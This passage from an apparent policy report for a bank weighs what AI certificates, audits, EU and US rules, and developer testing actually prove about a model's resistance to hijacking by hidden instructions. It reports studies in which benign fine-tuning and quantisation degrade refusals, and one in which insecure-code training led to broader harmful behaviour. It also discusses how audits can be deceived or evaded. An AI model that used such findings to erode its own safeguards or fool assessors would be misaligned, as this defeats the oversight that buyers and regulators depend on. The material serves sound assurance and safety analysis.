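Only one standard for the AI Act has got this far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October. Several others were still drafts:

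- CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027.
- CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in the same month.
- CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, has a planned publication date of May 2027.

The cybersecurity standard would help the bank most, because it aims to give objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its security goal. If the Commission takes as long over it as over EN 18286, about three months, it could become a harmonised standard in spring 2027. Until then, a provider can claim the presumption of conformity for its management system but not for its product's resistance to attack. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* identified ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, as the preferred basis for third-party assessment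 of high-risk systems. Assessors using it will also need requirements for the product itself.

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but their standards have legal effects. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that manufacturers who rely on harmonised standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters to buyers who rely on the presumption of compliance, because whoever writes the cybersecurity standard will in effect decide which attacks a provider has to consider.

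### What the EU asks of model developers

The EU regulates foundation models directly, mainly by requiring documentation. The AI Governance Handbook (2026) notes that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces, the AI Act covers everyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are established, so American and Chinese developers have the same duties as European ones.

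The technical documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and licence, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The developer doesn't publish this documentation but gives it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models don't have to include results of attack tests.

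If Granite qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption, IBM doesn't even have to prepare this file. The bank would then learn almost nothing about hijacking from a statement that Granite complies with the Act's rules for models.

Developers of models with systemic risk have to do more, and an open licence doesn't excuse them. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and document their test methods and results. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Compliance is therefore much stronger evidence for these models than for smaller ones. But systemic risks are large-scale harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and a developer could study these thoroughly without checking for ordinary errors, such as mixing up two borrowers.

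The AI Office doesn't approve any of these models before release. It can demand information afterwards, test a model itself, and ask the Commission to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a date the postponement didn't change, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments also widened the office's role.

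#### Signing the Code of Practice

Some suppliers mention that they have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can use this voluntary code, published in 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for developers of models with systemic risk. IBM has signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it complies.

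A developer that signs the code promises to work in certain ways. The Commission judged the code adequate, but it didn't examine each signatory's models before accepting the signature. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, analyses Commitment 8, one of the safety chapter's many commitments about organisation. Commitment 8 requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

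"Assurance" here is a role that the developer assigns, not a certificate. A buyer can infer that someone at the company is responsible for checking its risk management, much as with ISO/IEC 42001. The code's provisions on testing are more useful to a buyer. Under its safety chapter, signatories bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early and couldn't find an evaluator. A bank considering one of the largest models could ask whether outsiders tested it and whether the developer will share their report.

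### The American voluntary framework

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Its main instrument is pre-release testing under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the order's text, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a procedure:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack.
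2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

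Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

The administration finalised the framework in August but hasn't published it, so what outsiders know comes from journalists. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret, and The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) says the framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national-security risks, but a person familiar with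 the briefing said that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Companies should reportedly submit models that are nearly ready for launch, not early versions.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Their developers avoid a review but may lose customers as a result. Nolan reports a worry that buyers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and also reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework.

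If a developer says that its model went through the review, a bank can infer that the developer cooperated with the government and that officials didn't prevent the release. The bank would be wrong to treat the review as a quality mark, because the benchmark measures how well a model attacks computer systems. A high score is a reason for officials to worry about what criminals could do with the model, and it doesn't show how well the model resists hidden instructions. The bank also can't read the criteria or the results. CAISI's published tests are more useful to a buyer because they describe the attacks and give some of the results.

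#### Does it work as a licence?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed any licence, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them from the public. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner concludes that the government now determines the standards that models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them, and that no company would feel free to refuse after what happened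 to Anthropic.

The government rejects this description. In CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official said that the government doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases. The government also has less legal power than it would under a licensing scheme. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't have created such a scheme by executive order without authority from an existing or new statute. The Harvard Law Review considers export rules a strained basis for the action against Anthropic. The government dropped its planned control category for model weights in May 2025.

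Companies may be unable to ignore the government even though its legal authority is doubtful. OpenAI changed its launch two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its models, which supports Conner's account for the few developers at the frontier. But a buyer can infer much less from this system than from an ordinary licence, such as one for a medicine, where doctors can find out what the manufacturer had to prove. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American system arbitrary and suggests that a long dispute with Anthropic influenced the June decision more than any danger from the model. If that is even partly true, a release or a ban may reflect politics as well as safety.

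Other critics think the order doesn't go far enough. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is what a workable mandatory system would need, although the order rules out such a system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for decisions about AI to rest on verifiable evidence rather than "institutional faith". The bank can't verify a secret review, so it would have to rely on such faith.

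China's government has more formal control over AI products. According to the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, it can block its citizens from using particular products and decides what they may output. A Chinese model's availability in China may therefore reflect its political content, so it is weak evidence that the model resists hijacking.

### State laws in the US

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the first two. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty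 of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

These laws apply to developers based on size, and in California an open licence does not exempt them. SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in revenue. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it. IBM easily exceeds the revenue limit, but its estimate of the computation used to train Granite 3.0 8B is about 1/177 of the law's threshold.

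A developer that complies with SB 53 has published a safety plan and is legally required to report serious incidents. The bank can read the plan and compare it with the developer's conduct. However, the plan concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A letter that disclosed one borrower's details to another would fall far below that threshold.

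The Illinois audits could give buyers better evidence because an outsider will check the developer every year, but how much better depends on what the auditors examine. If they only compare the developer's records with its published framework, the result will resemble an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, and a developer with a weak framework could still pass. If they also run or repeat security tests, buyers could learn something about the security of the models.

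Federal legislation may override all three laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write the three laws' requirements into federal law and then stop states from making their own. Pillsbury reports on a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws. A supplier's statement of compliance with the Illinois audit rule will matter only if the rule is still in force in 2028.

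### Should governments require outside assessment?

Neither the EU nor the US requires an independent assessment of every foundation model before release. While the EU's code was being drafted, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that the code should require one for the most powerful general-purpose models. By assessment they mean an independent review of the developer's risk management, together with tests that try to get harmful output from the model.

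Their central argument is that a developer testing its own model has a financial stake in the result and, because the methods are so unsettled, a great deal of freedom in choosing the tests. CAISI's work on hijacking showed that the same model can look secure or insecure depending on which attacks the tester uses. EU law already requires outside assessment for syringes and boilers, and the largest online platforms undergo an independent audit every year, although assessors for them were also scarce at first.

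Soder and Oueslati also argue that buyers need the information. A car manufacturer is usually powerful enough to demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small firm that wants to build on a large company's model must accept it as offered or go without it. Without a mandatory assessment, each such firm must either run its own tests or accept a risk it can't measure. One assessment of the model would be cheaper than hundreds by its users.

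The main objection is that assessment costs fall hardest on small developers. In an invented example, a $500,000 assessment would equal 0.5% of a $100 million training budget but half of a $1 million one. AEI, an American free-market think tank, warns that government vetting can shield established companies from competition, and NTIA recorded the same worry about licensing. The burden could be heavier still for open-weight models, because a small team that gives its model away has no sales from which to recover the cost.

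Soder and Oueslati reply that the cost is minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. They expect small developers to benefit too, because guaranteed demand would create more assessors and lower their prices. The reply is convincing for the largest companies, but for small developers it depends on a market that doesn't exist yet. A threshold that exempted small developers would protect them more reliably.

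The other objection, raised in a comment to NTIA, is that a licensing rule could delay corrections to faulty products as well as new products. If a researcher found a way to hijack Granite, the bank would want IBM's repaired version at once, not after a month of assessment. A rule could allow urgent repairs to be released first and assessed later, but a repair can introduce new faults, so somebody would still have to test it. Another comment warned that checks before release may not show how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings.

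Because assessors are scarce, Soder and Oueslati proposed exempting any developer that can't find a qualified one within four weeks. The final code has a similar exception for signatories whose models have systemic risk. Soder and Oueslati also wanted the AI Office to set up an accreditation scheme for evaluators, which would give buyers some reason to trust the results.

The case for mandatory assessment is strongest for these most powerful models, because their failures could harm people who never chose to use them and their developers can easily afford it. The case that it would protect the bank is weaker, because the same threshold would probably exempt Granite and an assessor looking for catastrophic risks might not test a loan assistant's weaknesses. Models are also harder to assess than syringes, because everyone agrees what a sterile syringe is but nobody has set an accepted pass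 mark for resistance to hidden instructions. Requiring developers to give buyers the methods and results of their hijacking tests would cost much less than a full assessment and help the bank more. Without such a rule, the bank can ask for this information in its contract with a supplier, but the small firms that concern Soder and Oueslati rarely have the bargaining power to insist.

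## Whether the certifier can be believed

IBM chose Schellman to audit its AI management system, and companies normally pay for their own certification audits. The bank relies on the result but has no part in hiring the auditor. A client who finds a certifier too strict can hire another next time. If the certifier is lenient, a buyer relying on the certificate may never find out how lenient. This doesn't mean that Schellman went easy on IBM. But the bank's argument assumes that the assessor was free to report a failure, and there is some reason to doubt that because most certifiers depend on the companies they audit for income.

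Certifiers also have reasons to be strict. A certifier that issues false certificates can lose its accreditation and reputation, and its clients gain little from their certificates once buyers stop believing them. Researchers have measured the net effect of these competing pressures in two other markets, environmental audits and website seals.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Audit teams needed scientific or engineering degrees and fresh approval every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while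 a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They picked about half of the plants at random and made four changes for them:

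- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

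The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Engineers repeated readings at a sample of those plants and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would look plausible. At the plants with the new arrangement, false readings of this kind were 80% less common, or about 6% of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors. The plants also polluted less once they faced honest reports, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

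Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think each depends on the others. For example, a higher fee without repeat visits might have left auditors with more money for the same false reports. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. A large certifier with clients around the world has more reputation to lose than a small audit firm in Gujarat. Pollution is also easier to check than a developer's risk controls, because a second laboratory can measure the same chimney, while two competent auditors may disagree about whether the controls are suitable.

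The experiment is still a serious warning for buyers of AI certificates. Gujarat already had rules on qualifications, limits on repeat work and penalties for cheating, but false reports were common anyway. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers work under similar kinds of rules, and their clients also choose and pay them. The closest equivalent of the repeat visits would be a second team re-examining a random sample of the records an auditor had approved, or rerunning a sample of the attack tests.

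### Which companies want a seal

A certificate can mislead buyers even if the certifier is honest, because companies decide whether to apply. If the checks are easy to pass, the companies most eager for a seal may be those that buyers would otherwise distrust, because they gain the most from it. Economists call this adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) looked for it among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind.

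The study covered about half a million popular websites and used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's programs entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages it received. They also installed the sites' downloads on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. About 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal.

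A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had it, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy sites. A visitor who saw the seal therefore had reason to be slightly more suspicious than before.

Edelman blames weak checks and the way TRUSTe was paid. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' statements about themselves, and it earned a fee when it certified a site but not when it refused. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints from users since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

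TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. It could also have pointed out that SiteAdvisor tested for spyware and the amount of email a site sent, which the seal's rules did not restrict. Edelman accepts that the tests match the rules imperfectly but argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. The study therefore shows that the seal attracted untrustworthy sites and covered less than visitors assumed.

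BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the study (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with such small numbers this could be luck. But its checks were slow, few sites applied, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

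An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is much more thorough than TRUSTe's checks were, which should deter some companies that couldn't pass. But a developer with a poor reputation still has more to gain from the certificate than one that buyers already trust. Researchers could test for adverse selection by comparing how often the same attacks hijack models from certified and uncertified developers.

### Delve and LiteLLM

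Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, and advertises that it can get them through in days. In March 2026 deepdelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers, accused the company of fraud. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, gave customers ready-made evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and used audit firms that signed the reports without checking them.

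The main evidence comes from a spreadsheet of links to customers' reports, which Delve accidentally left public. The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. Delve denies issuing fake reports. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the accusations were false, their audit reports were valid and the exposed links led to drafts.

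The shared sentence is weak evidence, because honest firms use templates too and a draft may contain text that the auditor later replaces. The identical test results are harder to explain. All 259 type 2 reports said that the auditor couldn't test one control because the company had made no significant changes to people or their roles. Suppose that each company had only a 5% chance of making such a change during the period its report covered. The chance that none of the 259 did so would be

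0.95<sup>259</sup> ≈ 0.0000017,

or less than one in 500,000. The sentence was therefore almost certainly in the template before anyone had looked at the companies. The drafts can't show whether an auditor then did the work before signing, and that is what decides whether the final reports were fake.

The price is another warning sign, if deepdelver's account is accurate. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, that would be only $30 an hour. As in Gujarat, a price below the cost of the work suggests that some of the work may not be done.

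The dispute has had consequences, but they don't settle whether the accusations are true. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the company and Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, have "parted ways". *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the law firm Jackson Lewis, still called the accusations "allegations" in May. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* reports that the AICPA has promised action against its members if the auditors turn out to have worked without a licence, outside its peer review system or below professional standards. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certificates may be legally liable if the certificates are flawed.

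LiteLLM, the open-source library for calling models, was a Delve customer. In March 2026 it shipped malware for some hours while displaying SOC 2 and ISO 27001 badges. This incident and the accusations against Delve support different conclusions, so the incident does not prove the accusations.

If the accusations are true, LiteLLM's badges may have been worthless, because nobody had independently checked the controls behind them. But even properly earned badges would not have ruled out the attack, since neither a SOC 2 examination nor an ISO 27001 audit checks each new release for malware. A careful audit might have made the attack less likely by leading LiteLLM to protect its release process better, but companies with sound certificates still get hacked. Regardless of the badges, a bank that had pinned an earlier version of the software would not have installed the infected one.

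### Who checks the accountants

Accountants who issue SOC 2 reports already have some oversight. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains that other professionals must review the auditing work of each firm in its programme every three years. Lema, which sells software for managing suppliers' risks, points out that a new firm can sell reports for some time before its first review, which a dishonest firm could exploit.

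The AICPA has since told peer reviewers to pay more attention to SOC 2 examinations. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* links the guidance to the growing number of these examinations that firms carry out. According to CertPro, a compliance company, the guidance encourages reviewers to look at several examinations when a firm does many of them, and to assess how the firm uses templates and automation. A reviewer who compares several reports might notice that an auditor gave the same conclusions to hundreds of clients, which can't be seen from one report.

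### Four levels of assurance

An honest auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company controls what the auditor sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels are meant for developers of frontier AI, which the paper defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They differ mainly in what the auditor can access and what the auditor must take on trust.

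| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
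| AAL-3, high | Years with full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several separate teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little, apart from well-studied cryptography and the absence of wholly new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

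An auditor at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such tests would reveal glaring problems, but not a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get, which can expose carelessness or selective reporting. A company that set out to deceive the auditor could still succeed. AAL-3 is meant to catch most deception, and AAL-4 to satisfy even rival governments that want to verify a treaty.

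IBM's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no obvious place on this scale, because auditors can issue one without testing a model, while even an AAL-1 audit includes attacks on the system. Because Granite's weights are open, any outsider can study the model itself as thoroughly as an AAL-3 auditor would, and IBM can't limit that access. But outsiders don't get the full training data, the records of release decisions or interviews with staff, so open weights replace only part of an audit.

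The levels describe how thoroughly the auditor investigated, so an auditor could complete an AAL-3 audit and conclude with great confidence that a developer's security is terrible. A supplier that advertises a high-level audit should therefore also show the buyer what the auditor concluded.

Brundage and colleagues also warn about audits that are accurate but too narrow. An auditor may correctly find that a developer's best-known product is well protected but miss the weaker safeguards on a version made for one customer. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

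### An auditor of auditors

A published scale doesn't stop an auditor from claiming a level the work didn't reach. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and other firms. The new body would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings.

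They argue for a permanent body instead of a fixed rulebook because companies would learn to satisfy rules that are too rigid without becoming safer, and those rules would fall behind the technology. Rules that are too loose would lead companies to look for the auditor with the most convenient opinion. A body with technical staff could keep the goals fixed and revise the methods as attacks change. It would be outside the government so that it could pay enough to attract experts, but the government would have to approve its standards. To keep it independent, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

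Oversight alone doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because American companies still pay their own financial auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the post-Enron reform didn't require it. In 2013 they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

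Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. The payer could be an insurer, a regulator-run fund, the business customers who depend on the model, or the whole industry through a levy. They are most interested in insurers and regulators but recommend no particular arrangement, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies.

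Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and two work for AIUC. All of these organisations would gain from more demand for audits. But the proposal would also put such organisations under an inspector with the power to end their business, which is stricter oversight than most industries ask for themselves.

### The UK's three options

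Britain has started with the people who do the assessments. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's market for AI assurance, which covers testing, audits and similar services, but admits that the quality of what they sell is unclear. It considers three ways to improve it:

1. Professional certification or registration would show that an individual assessor has the right skills.
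2. Process certification would give a quality mark to a method, such as a particular way of testing a model for bias.
3. Accreditation would show that an assessment firm is competent and impartial.

The government chose the first option. It planned to bring together professional bodies and others to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, and to follow these later with a professional register. It considered the market too immature for the other two options. Certifying a method can be slow and expensive, and might suggest that experts agree on the method when they don't. Accreditation needs published standards to assess firms against, and few exist for AI so far. The roadmap doesn't cover certification of AI products, so it wouldn't give the bank a certificate for Granite.

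This plan and the one from Brundage and colleagues address different weaknesses. A register of qualified people makes assessors less likely to miss problems through ignorance. It does less to stop an assessor from hiding a problem to keep a client. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and official approval, and many still reported falsely. A voluntary code of ethics can't prevent this alone. A professional body that can expel dishonest members would help, as it does in medicine or law, but only if somebody checks members' work and buyers refuse to use expelled members.

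The British approach does have the advantage of being possible now. A regulator can't sensibly inspect audits until there are enough trained auditors and it has trained inspectors of its own.

### Cost, secrets and a shortage of assessors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. To limit the burden, they would match the audit level to the harm a mistaken audit could do and automate some of the work. That seems reasonable for the largest developers. A bank that wants to know whether its letter-drafting assistant obeys hidden instructions could test the assistant directly for much less.

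Developers also worry that an auditor with full access could leak a model's weights, or that one working for several competitors could carry ideas between them. The usual reply is that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict contracts. Developers can also restrict auditors to company premises, or use protected hardware that runs an auditor's tests without revealing the model to the auditor or the tests to the developer. The non-profit OpenMined has tried such hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. For Granite, the worry applies only to IBM's licensed training data and internal records.

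The British roadmap adds that companies sometimes give assessors too much information because nobody has told them what an assessor needs. It therefore calls for a list of the information each type of assessment requires. Buyers could also use such a list to ask whether the assessor received everything on it.

The shortage of assessors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. They suggest that large professional firms work with specialists and that universities supply researchers to train as auditors. But expanding quickly could make the independence problem worse, because many of the best-qualified people used to work for AI developers and still own shares in them. The proposal would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members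 do so if they disclose it.

There are also few frontier developers to audit. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence, and a specialist AI auditor might find it hard to stay below such a limit. If governments or insurers suddenly demanded more audits than these firms could do properly, the firms would be under pressure to do them less thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent watchdogs to publish figures at least every three months on how many audits existing firms can carry out and how good those audits are.

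## How long a certificate holds when the model changes

Even an honest, competent audit describes a model as it was on a particular date. The bank plans to fine-tune Granite on its own letters, quantise it and connect it to other software, and any of these changes could make an earlier finding false.

After a change, it makes more sense to check each certified claim separately than to ask whether the model is still the same. A claim needs checking if the change could have affected that property and nobody has tested it again. By the strictest standard, changing a single weight produces a different model, because the file gets a new hash. But a finding about who had the right to use the training data still holds after quantisation, since rounding the weights doesn't alter where the data came from. A finding that a bank's assistant can't send files outside the bank becomes false when the bank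 gives it an email account, although the hash stays the same.

| Change | What is different afterwards | Claims that may lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Refusals, resistance to attack, accuracy, and statements about training data and privacy |
| Quantisation | The precision of the weights | Refusals, resistance to attack and accuracy |
| Merging with another model | The weights, which now come from several models | Test results for any of the original models, and statements about origin and licence |
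| New system prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives before each task | Anything measured with the old instructions |
| Added tools | What the assistant can read and do | Limits on the harm that a hijacked assistant can cause |
| Supplier's update | Whatever the supplier controls, including weights and filters | Potentially every earlier test result |

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

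In 2023 Qi and co-authors reported that fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals even if the training data are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues measured this effect in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

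Some of the changes were very large. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests, but with 34% to 59% after light fine-tuning on general collections of instructions and answers. One version of Ministral-8B went from 24% to 92%.

The type of training data mattered. In the main experiment, which used seven models, general instruction data weakened refusals in 54 of 63 versions. School maths problems and medical exam questions did so in 3 of 42, and all three were versions of one model trained on the maths problems. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which the same maths problems weakened a Llama 2 model's refusals, so a dataset that leaves one model's refusals intact can weaken another's. The bank's letters are more like the general instruction data because they are free text written in response to a request,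 although Cao and colleagues did not test letters.

Repeating the same training can also give a different result, because training involves random choices. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data three times, the three versions typically differed by 5 percentage points in how often they complied with harmful requests, and in one case by 26. A certifier therefore can't approve a training procedure once and assume that every model made with it will behave alike.

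Cao and colleagues also examined why refusals weakened. They trained simple detectors (linear probes) on the original models' internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same detectors to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the detectors worked as well as before in all 138 versions. Just before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. A model's internal activity can therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after its refusals weaken, so an assessor who checked only for that distinction could wrongly pass a model that complies with most harmful requests.

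These results concern refusals, so they don't show how fine-tuning affects hijacking, but they are a good reason for the bank to run its hijacking test again. Fine-tuning may also have other side effects. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites a study in which models trained to write insecure code also showed broader harmful behaviour.

#### A legal threshold that fine-tuning rarely reaches

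Under EU law, a company that modifies another company's model may become the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation of the original training. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below it.

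For Granite 3.0 8B, a third of IBM's estimate is about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so fine-tuning all eight billion weights on ten million tokens of letters would take

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup>

operations, or about 1/400,000 of the threshold. The rule decides who has a provider's duties, and it would be unreasonable to impose all of them on every company that fine-tunes a model. But a bank that stays below the threshold can't infer that the original test results still apply.

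### Quantisation

People who quantise a model usually check that it still writes well, but this doesn't show whether it still refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality stayed about the same or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by between 12 and 68 points. In the worst case, a Llama model with one billion weights, the text quality score rose by 8 points while refusals fell sharply.

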